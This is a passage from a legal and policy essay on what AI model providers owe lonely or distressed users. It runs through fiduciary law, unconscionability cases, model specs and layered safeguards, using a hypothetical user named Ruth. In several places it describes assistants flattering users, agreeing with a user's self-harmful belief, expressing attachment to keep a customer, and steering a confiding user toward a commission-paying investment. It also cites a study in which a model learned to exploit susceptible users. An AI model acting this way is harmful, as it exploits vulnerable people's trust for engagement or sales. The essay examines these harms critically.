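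Fiduciary law is the only one of the three equitable doctrines that could apply to the harm involving Ruth's sister, because it doesn't require a transaction that a court could undo. Wilson would have used it in *Frame v Smith* to protect a father's relationship with his children, and McLachlin used it in *Norberg* to protect a patient from sexual exploitation. If a "substantial practical interest" is enough, Ruth's relationship with her sister, one of the few people she talks to, should qualify.

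Ruth would find it harder to show disloyalty. Wynrib used his power for his own gratification, and Simms was secretly working for the other side, but Ruth's provider earned nothing directly when the assistant agreed that her sister would be better off without her calls. If the reply was just bad advice, it was a failure of care, and in Australia that would end the fiduciary claim. In Canada a fiduciary also owes a duty of skill and competence, but a judge might well say this part of the claim belongs in negligence, as Sopinka did with the doctor's failure to treat Norberg.

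Lange treats flattery as two separate failures. Training an assistant to keep people engaged is disloyal when it puts the company's interest first, and the flattering reply itself lacks candour. On this view, Ruth's complaint would be stronger if the provider had trained the assistant to keep customers from leaving and that training had made it more agreeable. A woman who has stopped phoning her sister may spend more time with the assistant even if nobody at the company wanted her to.

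Even then, a court might have to decide whether Ruth's relationship with her sister was good for her before it could decide whether the assistant served her interests in discussing it. Judges make such decisions for children, but they are rightly reluctant to make them for competent adults. The $600 commission doesn't raise this problem, because whether the provider was disloyal depends on who paid whom and what Ruth knew about it. For the conversation about her sister, a court could avoid much of the problem by asking instead whether the assistant made any effort to find out why Ruth thought she was a burden before it agreed with her.

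### Can the terms of service prevent the duty?

Many providers would respond by adding a clause saying they aren't anyone's adviser or fiduciary. Such clauses can work. In *ASIC v Citigroup* (2007), an Australian judge upheld a letter in which an investment bank told a corporate client that it wasn't acting as a fiduciary. The client was a large company planning a takeover. It had its own lawyers and could have insisted on different terms.

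Ruth clicked "I agree" four months before she asked about investments. Marks argues that standard terms shouldn't remove the duty, because a company shouldn't be able to cultivate the trust people place in a fiduciary while refusing the responsibility that comes with it. Lange goes further, calling it settled doctrine that an undertaking can bind even when a contract disavows it. That is too confident as a general rule, since the bank's letter did prevent the duty. A court is more likely to treat the disclaimer as one piece of evidence and compare it with what the assistant later told Ruth. If the terms rule out financial advice but the assistant then tells her which product to buy, the disclaimer shouldn't count for much.

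A disclaimer is more convincing when the product's behavior matches it. If the assistant explained what a ten-year lock-up means but declined to recommend a particular product, Ruth would have little basis for claiming that the provider had undertaken to choose for her. Limiting the assistant in this way is a fair way for providers to avoid the duty, though it also makes the assistant less useful to people who can't afford a human adviser. The law professor Nita Farahany, whom Solove quotes, objects to companies that do the opposite in health care by offering a product that works as a health authority while claiming not to be one.

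The majority in *Hodgkinson* said that clients can expect an adviser to put their interests first unless the adviser discloses otherwise. If the provider told Ruth about the $600 before she bought, and she understood and agreed to it, her consent would give the provider a good defence. If the provider disclosed only in its terms of service that it "may receive compensation from partners", she wouldn't learn that it was being paid for this recommendation, or how much.

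### Loyalty and the provider's income

Fiduciaries can charge openly for their work, so a subscription is compatible with loyalty. Conflicts arise when the provider makes more money by serving the user less well. Lange draws on a traditional order of responses to such conflicts. A fiduciary should eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it should neutralise the conflict by keeping the conflicting interest from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it should stop the activity.

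Ruth's provider could refuse the commission or pass it on to her. It will still want her to renew, but it could keep that interest out of the conversation by handling cancellations on an ordinary settings page.

Advertising is a harder case. A labelled advertisement that is separate from the replies and doesn't influence them creates a fairly mild conflict. The conflict is much more serious if the system shows Ruth an advertisement for a dating service because of her saved note about loneliness. She confided that information to get a better conversation, and the provider would be using it to sell access to her. Marks and Erickson would both restrict this under a duty of confidentiality or privacy, even if the advertiser never saw the note.

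Engagement targets create the deepest conflict, because they can shape every reply. Lange separates three kinds of measurement. Training on signals that track real benefit to users creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings measure benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company leaves a known flaw in place because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. Lange thinks that with current training methods, it is hard to separate engagement from what the assistant learns to do, and that a company that can't separate them must stop.

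Whether that would rule out most existing assistants depends on facts that providers seldom publish. A company may count its returning customers each month without using that number to train its model. A flat subscription reduces the conflict of interest without removing it, so Erickson's claim that current assistants are designed to maximise engagement is too sweeping for products sold that way.

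To neutralise it, Lange mainly proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design and test the assistant. That would help stop a manager from making the assistant clingier. It would do less to stop a model from learning, through user approval, to exploit a few susceptible people, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The provider would have to test for that as well.

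## What does a provider know when its software infers distress?

Nobody at Ruth's provider has read her conversations. Its software wrote the note that she is lonely and feels she is a burden, and used that note when it talked to her about money. If a court counted only what employees knew, it would find that the provider knew nothing about her. Courts can avoid that result, but they disagree about how much a company must know before it has to act differently.

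### Degrees of knowledge

A party has actual knowledge when it is aware of a fact. It is wilfully blind when it suspects the fact and chooses not to check. It has constructive knowledge of whatever it ought to have found out, even if it suspected nothing. Warning signs can also put a party on inquiry, which means it has to take precautions before going ahead. If it skips them, a court may treat it as having known about the wrong they were meant to prevent.

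A sales manager who read Ruth's note would have actual knowledge of what it recorded. A manager who suspected that lonely customers were buying most of the ten-year investments, and cancelled a study that would have confirmed it, would be wilfully blind. A manager who never considered the possibility might have constructive knowledge if any sensible manager would have checked.

### A casino that took a gambler at his word

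*Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* sets the most demanding standard. Harry Kakavas lost $20.5 million playing baccarat at a Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006, and sued to get it back. The casino's staff knew that he had been treated for a gambling problem and had been losing millions in Las Vegas. They asked for a report from a psychologist, who wrote that she could not assess his suitability, but they readmitted him anyway.

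All seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected his claim. They held that he could have chosen to stay away, so he had no special disadvantage. Even if he had one, the staff hadn't recognised it, because he came across as a confident businessman who could afford to lose. They added that constructive knowledge would not be enough. A claimant had to prove "a predatory state of mind", although wilful ignorance would count as knowledge.

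Bigwood (2013), in *Still Curbing Unconscionability*, accepts the result but thinks the court did not need to rule on knowledge, since Kakavas had already lost on special disadvantage. He sees no evidence that the looser standard had caused problems in practice, but grants that the stricter standard is more coherent, because it is hard to exploit a weakness without knowing about it.

Ruth's provider could rely on *Kakavas* if it was merely indifferent to her. But Ruth described her condition to the assistant, whereas Kakavas hid his. The assistant also presents itself as being on her side, while gamblers and casinos openly try to beat each other. The judges distinguished Kakavas's case from one where a casino invites a widowed pensioner to cash her pension cheque and gamble with it, or one where it takes bets from someone who is evidently drunk.

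### A lender that arranged not to know

*Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 2022, concerned lenders who had organised their business to learn very little about their borrowers. Jeffrey Stubbings was unemployed, owned two mortgaged houses and wanted to buy a home. He borrowed nearly $1.2 million through a company with no assets, guaranteed the debt himself and put up all three properties as security. Interest was about $10,800 a month, and he defaulted in the third month.

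The lenders' solicitor, Mr Jeruzalski, dealt with borrowers only through intermediaries, and he kept almost no notes of what the intermediaries told him. He didn't ask about the borrowers' income. He assumed they had none, because otherwise they would have gone to a bank. He did require certificates from an outside lawyer and an accountant, on forms he had drafted, confirming that they had explained the risks.

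All five judges ruled for Stubbings. Three held that Jeruzalski had understood enough about Stubbings's vulnerability, and the disaster Stubbings faced, to make the deal unconscionable. They thought the certificates could be mere "window dressing". Justice Steward held that Jeruzalski ought to have known and was also wilfully blind, because he had suspected the truth and then done all he could to avoid confirming it. Justice Gordon relied on a statute and condemned the whole system the lenders had designed to "immunise" themselves from knowledge.

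It isn't clear how this fits with *Kakavas*. The three judges quoted with approval an older test that requires only that the stronger party "knows or ought to know" of the weakness. Giancaspro (2023), in *Still Jammed! Lingering Questions About the Statutory Unconscionability Doctrine*, complains that the court missed a chance to settle several questions, including when a defendant is wilfully blind.

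Much would depend on why a provider lacks information. A provider that kept emotional details out of its records because they would look bad in court would resemble Jeruzalski, while one that left them out to protect users' privacy would have a good explanation, even though the two databases might look identical. Jeruzalski also knew that his loans were dangerous for people without an income. Every provider knows that some of its users are lonely, but a $20 monthly subscription is hardly dangerous for them. An investment that locks up someone's savings for ten years is much more like his loans.

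### A trigger that anyone can see

For one kind of deal, English courts have a rule that largely avoids arguments about states of mind. Under *Etridge*, a bank is on inquiry whenever someone in a non-commercial relationship, such as a marriage, offers to guarantee the other person's debts. The bank must follow a set procedure, usually by getting written confirmation from a solicitor who has explained the risks to the guarantor in private. If it doesn't, a guarantor who acted under undue influence can escape the guarantee.

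The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) applied this to loans that are only partly for one person's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Mr Bishop. He persuaded her to swap her mortgage-free home and her savings for a house he was building. A bank later lent £384,000 against that house, knowing that £39,500 of it would pay off his car loan and credit card.

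Three lower courts sided with the bank because they saw the loan as joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a bank is on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a joint loan goes to pay one borrower's own debts. The judges chose a bright-line rule because lenders can apply it easily and the precautions are simple and inexpensive. The bank only had to read its own paperwork, which showed that about a tenth of the money was for Bishop's debts. It didn't have to notice that Waller-Edwards was vulnerable or guess whether Bishop was pressing her.

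Ruth couldn't use this rule, because her relationship with the provider is commercial and she hasn't guaranteed anyone's debts. But lawmakers could write a similar one for commissions. A seller that pays a provider for recommendations knows from its own contract that the buyer's adviser earns money from the sale. If every such sale above, say, $5,000 put the seller and the provider on inquiry, nobody would have to work out which buyers were lonely. Many buyers who needed no protection would also have to go through the procedure. The Supreme Court accepted that burden for guarantees, but not for ordinary joint loans, where it thought the risk too low. By the same reasoning, the rule probably wouldn't cover Ruth's $240 renewal.

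### Whose knowledge counts when nobody read the chat?

The lenders in *Stubbings* were responsible for what their solicitor knew because he was their agent. With an assistant, there may be no human who knew anything about the user.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market price. Quoine ran the exchange and had failed to update some of its systems. B2C2's automated software then sold at the inflated price in 13 trades, which Quoine reversed. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 should not profit from. As Cheong and Zou explain, the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from the time of programming until the trades, and found no evidence that the programmer had known of any such mistake. The contracts therefore stood.

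The engineers who trained Ruth's assistant had never heard of her, so the provider would usually pass this test. A company would fail it if it built its assistant to exploit lonely users, or later learned that the assistant was doing so and left it running. The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which do exactly what the programmer specified, and left open how to treat systems that learn, such as language models.

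The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood in the circumstances. He thought any such trader would have realised at once that a computer system had broken down. A court using his approach for Ruth could ask whether an honest human adviser, with the same notes and chats, would have doubted that she could judge the investment. The provider might object that no human could read millions of conversations, but it chose to have software conduct them, and the software processes every one.

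Another approach is to examine how the company works. *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (High Court of Australia, 2024) concerned a college that sold online courses for up to $20,000. The government paid the fees, and students then owed it the money plus 20%. The college's recruiters worked on commission, and managers knew the recruiters might sign up people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course. So staff phoned applicants, generally two days after they applied, when the recruiter wouldn't be there. The college also withdrew students who never went online and couldn't be reached before the first fees fell due. In September 2015, after a drop in enrolments, it abandoned both safeguards.

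The college lost, despite arguing that it had not intended the harm those safeguards prevented. The law firm Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that removing them was unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. The regulator brought the case under a consumer statute and didn't have to show that anyone at the college knew about a particular student's weakness.

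Suppose Ruth's provider had once made users wait a day before large purchases, noticed that many changed their minds, and removed the delay to increase sales. A regulator could make a strong case from the design records alone. A provider that had never had a waiting period would be harder to pursue, because it would never have removed a safeguard to increase sales. This difference could make companies wary of trying protections they might later want to drop.

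Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, offers a theory for this approach called systems intentionality. She argues that a company's systems, policies and practices show what it knows and intends, so a court needn't find a guilty individual. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), Bant points out that Justices Gordon and Edelman cited her model and used reasoning consistent with it. They were two of the seven judges, so YourLifeChoices' *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* goes too far in presenting the idea as the whole court's finding.

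The theory works well when people designed the harmful feature. It is less convincing when a model learned the behavior by itself, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A company that trains a model on user ratings clearly wants approval, but it seems a stretch to say the company also intends to exploit its most susceptible users, at least until it discovers what is happening and continues.

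In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should hold AI programs, and the people and companies that use them, to objective standards instead of looking for intentions. A court might presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the company took reasonable care to reduce the risk. Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human agent with software shouldn't reduce a company's duty.

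If a human adviser would have to slow down before selling Ruth the investment, the provider shouldn't escape the same obligation by automating the adviser's job. But a standard of reasonable care conflicts with *Kakavas*, where carelessness wasn't enough to undo a bargain, so Australian courts might need a statute to apply that standard to a case like hers. Judges would also have to decide what a reasonable provider would notice.

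### A note, a score, a passing conclusion and a missing signal

The provider's position also depends on the form the information takes in the system. The table lists four possibilities at the moment Ruth agrees to the investment and how courts might treat each.

| What the system has | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved note that she is lonely | Arguable, if the system used the note | Possible, if the provider kept staff away from such notes so that it could deny knowing | Likely |
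| A classifier score | Unlikely, since it is only an estimate | Possible, if the score was high and the provider chose not to check | Depends on the classifier's accuracy |
| A conclusion in the model's reasoning, never stored | Arguable, while the system is using it | Possible, if the provider discards reasoning to avoid a record | Likely, if the conversation made the conclusion obvious |
| Nothing, because the provider never looked | No | Only if it suspected what it would find | Only if a reasonable provider would have looked |

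The saved note is the strongest evidence. A provider that uses a record to make its assistant more persuasive can't easily claim not to know what it contains. But the note may be wrong or out of date. It also records only that Ruth is lonely, and many lonely people can judge an investment well. The note would be better evidence that she might be at a special disadvantage than that she actually was.

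Whether a classifier score gives a provider knowledge depends mostly on the classifier's accuracy. One flag from a detector as weak as the one Sehgal and colleagues tested shouldn't count as knowledge. Justice Steward quoted a definition that confines wilful blindness to cases where one can almost say that the defendant actually knew. Consistently high scores from a good detector over four months might meet that definition. The provider also chooses the score that triggers a flag, and a court could ask why it chose that threshold.

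The third possibility arises because many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. A model might infer that Ruth is grieving and will respond well to reassurance, reassure her about the investment, and keep no record of that reasoning. Discarding it wouldn't change what the system had inferred at the time of the sale, which is when courts assess knowledge. But written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the reply, so a court should be careful about treating one sentence of it as the provider's state of mind. It would matter more whether the assistant used the inference to protect her or to sell to her.

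If the provider never looked for signs of distress, it would be safe under *Kakavas* unless it suspected distress and chose not to check. Whether it had constructive knowledge would depend on the kind of distress. Providers already screen for explicit suicidal statements, so one that ignored them would fall well below the industry standard. It would be harder to blame a provider for not screening for loneliness, because that screening is still unreliable.

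None of this would matter under a rule like the one in *Waller-Edwards*. If the commission and the size of the purchase triggered the precautions, the provider would owe them to Ruth in all four situations.

### The reward for not looking

A duty that depends on knowledge puts careful providers at a disadvantage. A company that builds a loneliness detector to protect its users also creates evidence against itself, while a competitor that doesn't check for loneliness can say it didn't know.

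Such a duty could also change how providers store information. Ruth can read and delete a saved note if the service shows users their notes. If those notes created liability, a provider might stop saving them and have the model infer her mood again each evening. The assistant might remain almost as persuasive, but Ruth would lose the only record she could inspect.

The most direct way to remove the advantage of ignorance is to impose a duty to look for distress, but, like China's draft rules, this would require providers to monitor everyone's emotions. People may also object to being assessed. In *Kakavas*, the trial judge observed that wrongly labelling a wealthy patron a problem gambler might cause serious offence, and the High Court doubted that Kakavas would have cooperated with an inquiry into his personality. A duty to look makes sense for explicit signs of a crisis, but it is hard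 to justify for loneliness or low self-worth.

A second option is to base the duty on obvious signs, like the gambler's drunkenness in *Kakavas*. Suppose a user writes that she hasn't slept since the funeral and can't follow the figures. The assistant has to process those words to answer, so the provider couldn't avoid the duty by leaving out a distress classifier. Lawyers would argue about how much of the record counts. A fair rule would include whatever the system drew on for its reply, so an old note about loneliness would count if it helped shape the sales pitch. The main weakness of this option is that it would do little to protect people who don't say much about their troubles.

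The third option would trigger the heightened duty whenever a provider drew on what a user had confided when choosing, timing or wording an offer that earned it money. The provider couldn't plead ignorance, because it knows how it makes its money. It could avoid the duty by showing everyone the same offers, on a page with no access to their conversations, and users would be better off if it did.

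It is hard to tell which information shaped a reply, because a language model uses everything in its context at once. When the assistant told Ruth that it would miss her, its memory of their evenings may have influenced the wording even if nobody designed it to. A workable rule would probably have to treat any offer made within a remembered conversation as personalised. That would also cover an assistant that suggests running shoes in the right size, so lawmakers would need to exempt small purchases, as the Supreme Court exempted trivial debts.

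This trigger seems better than the other two for Ruth's investment, since it depends on facts the provider controls and doesn't require anyone to diagnose her. It can't help in the conversation about her sister, because the assistant wasn't selling anything. An obvious-signs rule could help there, since what Ruth wrote about her sister was a warning sign.

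## What should an assistant do differently for a vulnerable user?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look after a user's wellbeing without taking over the user's decisions. That aim doesn't settle what an assistant should do when Ruth tries to cancel, asks about an investment or writes that her sister would be better off without her. Much of what she needs is worth giving every user. The rest depends on what the assistant can tell about her, and the more a measure interferes with her choices, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

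### What providers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version, introduced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and a new section covers how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what someone wants. Users who want the model to take a particular side have to ask for it. The model shouldn't infer this from what it thinks they would like to hear.

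*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines people's agency if it "privately decides" what they really want. One example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help him think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about his later opinion as a decision he has already made.

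Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Ruth's sister is a difficult case. People often change their minds about an angry email by morning, but Ruth may have felt like a burden for months and may still feel that way after thinking it over.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is written mainly for the model itself. It asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life. It generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. One reason is that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might draw the broader lesson that protecting itself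 matters more than meeting that person's needs.

They accept that rules work better when mistakes would do serious harm or judgment may not be reliable enough. By that test, a provider should have a firm rule about commissions, because its income could distort the advice. The conversation about Ruth's sister is better left to judgment. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, gave a fair description of what that judgment would require in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She said that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, as long as it isn't harsh.

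OpenAI has been more specific about attachment. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from its staff, describes a default personality that is warm but doesn't try to form emotional bonds. The model also shouldn't suggest that it has romantic interests or fears death, since hints of an inner life would encourage unhealthy dependence. An assistant that followed this policy wouldn't tell Ruth that it would miss her. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

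These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 even though it had recognised problems with it.

Companion apps sell a character to talk to, so their providers can't simply tell the model to avoid emotional bonds. Character.AI instead put a notice in the text box warning that everything its characters say is made up. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that users can know this and still become deeply involved, because they treat a chatbot as a character in a story they are helping to write, and the story can move them as a novel does. If that is right, many users already know what the notice tells them. The paper still holds the companies morally responsible for foreseeable harm because,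 unlike a novelist, a company can monitor how people use its chatbot and change it after release.

### Breaks, rerouting and trusted contacts

OpenAI has also moved sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones, and ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. For users under 18, OpenAI promises stronger guardrails and more encouragement to seek offline support when a conversation becomes risky. Character.AI went further and stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025.

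In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a feature that lets adult ChatGPT users name another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they also think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, without sharing any chat details.

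This avoids several problems with a general duty to warn. The user picks the contact in advance, hears about a possible alert before the contact does, and can remove the contact at any time. A person also checks the software's assessment before anyone else is told.

But Ruth would probably have named her sister, and the assistant has just agreed that her sister would be better off without her. Some of the loneliest users will have nobody to name, so they can't use the feature. It also covers only self-harm, so it wouldn't respond if Ruth just stopped calling.

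### Testing answers against the user's circumstances

A reply can look safe to a tester who knows nothing about the user and still be dangerous for that user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured this difference. They collected Reddit requests for advice on health and personal finance, had a language model turn them into questions anyone might ask, and put those questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

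People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

| Who the judge thought was asking | Approximate safety score |
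|---|---|
| A generic user | 5 (safe) |
| A user with low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| A user with medium vulnerability | 4 for health; about the same as for a generic user for finance |
| A user with high vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

Scores dropped two points for highly vulnerable users with all three models and in both subjects. The models hadn't seen the users' profiles, so the low scores don't mean they ignored what they knew about someone. An answer that suits one person can endanger another, and a provider that tests its assistant only on a generic user won't notice the danger.

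Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. The gap did not fully close, whether they added the facts that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to mention or the facts that professionals judged most important for safe advice.

These results depend heavily on one AI judge, whose ratings the researchers didn't check against human experts on a large scale. The judge may simply have rated more cautiously whenever a profile described a client as ill and in debt. The three models are more than a year old, and the profiles describe people with much greater problems than loneliness alone. Still, the result matters for Ruth because her assistant has far more than five facts about her in its memory. It could use them to sell to her, but also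 to recognize that a ten-year investment doesn't suit her.

Providers have mostly tested how their models respond to distress that appears in the conversation. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65% to 80%. The reduction alone doesn't show how often the model still failed. A 65% cut would leave a failure rate of 14% if the model had failed 40% of the time, but 1.4% if it had failed 4% of the time. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, so it now looks for some problems that a crisis test would miss.

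The most relevant result for Ruth's sister comes from Anthropic, which found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations based on the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter, and trained newer models on them. This didn't require detecting which users were lonely. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

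### When is a protection worth applying?

Whether a protection does more good than harm depends on how many of the people who receive it need it. Call that share *p*. Suppose that each person who needs the protection gains *B* on average, and each of the others loses *C*. The protection is worth applying if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose an assistant suggests waiting a day before a $30,000 purchase, and the wait keeps one in a hundred lonely buyers from losing the whole sum. This saves lonely buyers an average of $300 each. If the inconvenience costs the other buyers $10 each, the wait is worthwhile as long as more than 3.2% of buyers are lonely. With 20% of users lonely, the provider should suggest the wait to everyone and doesn't need to detect who is lonely.

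Suppose the assistant refuses to discuss the purchase at all. This might save lonely buyers the same $300 but cost the others $200 each in useful advice, so it would be worthwhile only if more than 40% of the people it refused were lonely. With a detector as weak as the one Sehgal and colleagues tested, only about 28% of the people flagged as lonely would be, so refusing them wouldn't be justified.

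A detector is therefore useful only for measures that make sense for flagged users but not for the average user. Everyone should get a measure that makes sense for the average user, and a flag doesn't justify one that makes no sense even for flagged users. With 20% of users lonely and 28% of flags correct, the detector would change the decision only for measures whose break-even point falls between those two figures. The dollar amounts here are invented, and they leave out harms such as the insult of having software decide that you can't handle your own money. They still show why the duty should come in layers, with some protections for everyone and others only for flagged users.

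| When it applies | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Always | Never uses guilt or affection to keep a customer or make a sale; states any commission; suggests a wait before a very large purchase; offers crisis support when someone mentions suicide |
| Weak signs, such as a saved note about loneliness or several sad conversations | Keeps offers out of personal conversations; asks questions before agreeing with harsh self-criticism; takes an interest in the other people in the user's life |
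| Strong signs, such as a user saying that she can't follow the figures or is thinking of harming herself | Delays its part in a large sale; points the user to independent help; brings in a human reviewer if there may be serious danger |

Anthropic graded users' vulnerability on a similar scale in its research on disempowerment. A provider that did this in live conversations would have to be much more careful, because a mistake would affect how the assistant treated the person. A single classifier score shouldn't count as a strong sign unless the user's own words support it.

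### The renewal

When Ruth says she wants to cancel, the assistant should tell her when her plan ends and how to keep a copy of her conversations. It could ask once why she is leaving. Any customer should be treated this way, so it doesn't matter whether the provider knows she is lonely.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already had a comparable rule for politics, which barred the model from writing a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor (OpenAI, 2025). If it is wrong to help a user play on someone's insecurities, a provider can hardly defend playing on its own customers' insecurities to sell subscriptions.

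The saved note gives the assistant a small additional duty not to bring up a discount two weeks later while Ruth is talking about her husband. The provider can list the discount on its pricing page, where she can find it if she wants it.

### The investment

If Ruth asks what she should do with $30,000, the assistant owes her everything it would owe her if she were happy. It should give her a specific answer, because she is an adult and a vague suggestion to consult a professional would be of little use if she can't afford one. It should also disclose the $600 commission and the ten-year lock-up, and ask whether she might need the money sooner.

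Weak signs of vulnerability affect when the assistant can bring up savings or investments. It shouldn't turn a conversation about grief into one about savings, for example. It also shouldn't assume that a lonely person can't understand an investment. If Ruth raises the subject herself, the assistant shouldn't give her less information because of her saved note.

Suppose, however, that Ruth writes that she hasn't slept since the anniversary of her husband's death, can't follow the figures and wants the money dealt with tonight. The provider should delay its own part in the sale for a day and suggest an adviser whom neither it nor the seller pays. This would avoid profiting from her distress, and she would keep control of her money because she could still go to the seller directly.

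Ruth may find even this patronising. The assistant can make it less so by explaining the delay and ending it automatically, so she never has to prove she has recovered. If the price might change overnight, the provider could give up its commission instead of making her wait, which would remove its own reason to hurry her.

Ruth could also choose the protection herself. On a good day, she might tell the assistant to delay any purchase over $1,000 that she makes after 11 p.m. This would answer Lange's objection that a company has no business deciding how its users should live, because the user would have authorised the delay. But many people won't think to use an option like this until after they needed it.

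### The sister

A user named Ruth writes that her sister would be better off without her calls. The assistant shouldn't agree, but it shouldn't insist that her sister loves her, since it has no way of knowing. It could ask what happened on the last call and whether her sister has ever said anything like that. If Ruth describes a sister who enjoys the calls, the assistant can point out that this doesn't fit her fear. If she describes years of insults, calling less often may be sensible.

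The question is worth asking even without the saved note, but the note makes it more important. Feeling like a burden can be a warning sign for suicide, so the assistant should also ask Ruth plainly whether she has thought about ending her life. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking people about suicide gives them the idea, although the studies it covered didn't involve chatbots.

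If Ruth says yes, the assistant should give her a crisis line and keep talking to her. A reply with only a phone number might feel like a rejection, and could seem to her to confirm that she is a burden. This is a practical example of Askell and colleagues' worry about a model that always refers people elsewhere. A referral works better as part of a conversation, for example if the assistant offers to help her plan what to say when someone picks up.

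If she says no, the provider has no good reason to have an employee read about her family. The assistant can stay curious about her sister and perhaps ask the next week whether they have spoken. Alberts's *Beyond Interaction* lists limits on personal development among the risks of relationships with assistants, alongside the exploitation of emotional dependence. An assistant that was always easier to talk to than Ruth's sister, and never encouraged Ruth to make the harder call, would risk limiting her personal development even if it never sold her anything.

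### Should the assistant tell her why?

If an assistant told Ruth it was being careful because she seemed lonely, it would probably embarrass her. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new guidance is to use context silently or naturally when possible, without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of a request. That works for tone, because people often adjust to a friend's mood without explaining themselves.

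A general statement in the settings would be enough for mild changes, such as keeping discounts out of sad conversations, but it works less well for decisions that affect what a user can do or see. If the assistant silently stopped discussing certain products with Ruth, she couldn't object or correct a mistaken note. The provider should therefore explain any delay or restriction when it happens, and the assistant should answer honestly if she asks whether it is treating her differently.

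The risk of stigma is greater if people outside the conversation can see the label. A note that Ruth is lonely might help the assistant ask her a better question, but if an insurer or employer saw it, it could only hurt her.

### Is detection a form of surveillance?

An assistant has to process what Ruth writes in order to reply, so it can notice that she sounds sad without collecting anything new. But if the provider also calculates a score in the background, stores it under her name and updates it every night, it creates a new record about her. Ruth asked for a conversation and may never have agreed to a continuous assessment of her mental health.

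European data protection law may restrict these assessments. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, including data about a person's health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this prohibition can also cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, such as a partner's name that reveals a person's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a file that marks a user as probably depressed likely contains health data, even if she never mentioned a diagnosis. Loneliness isn't an illness, so it is less clear whether the prohibition covers a note that records only that a user is lonely.

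The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person can't give consent. It might cover an emergency in which a user has lost consciousness, but not months of mood scores. A provider that wanted to screen all its European users for depression would probably have to ask them first, and some of the people it most wanted to find would refuse.

The layered duty needs much less information, and its universal protections need none. An assistant can respond to most weak signs using the current conversation and whatever memory the user has already agreed to, without scoring her. Strong signs are mostly things she says outright. If a provider does keep a flag, it should keep it away from staff and systems that sell things, and delete it after a while because grief and insomnia often pass.

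A user who turns memory off would then get less protection from the middle layer. That seems acceptable, because she has chosen to have the assistant know less about her and would keep the protections that don't depend on knowing about her.

### Would it be better to protect everyone equally?

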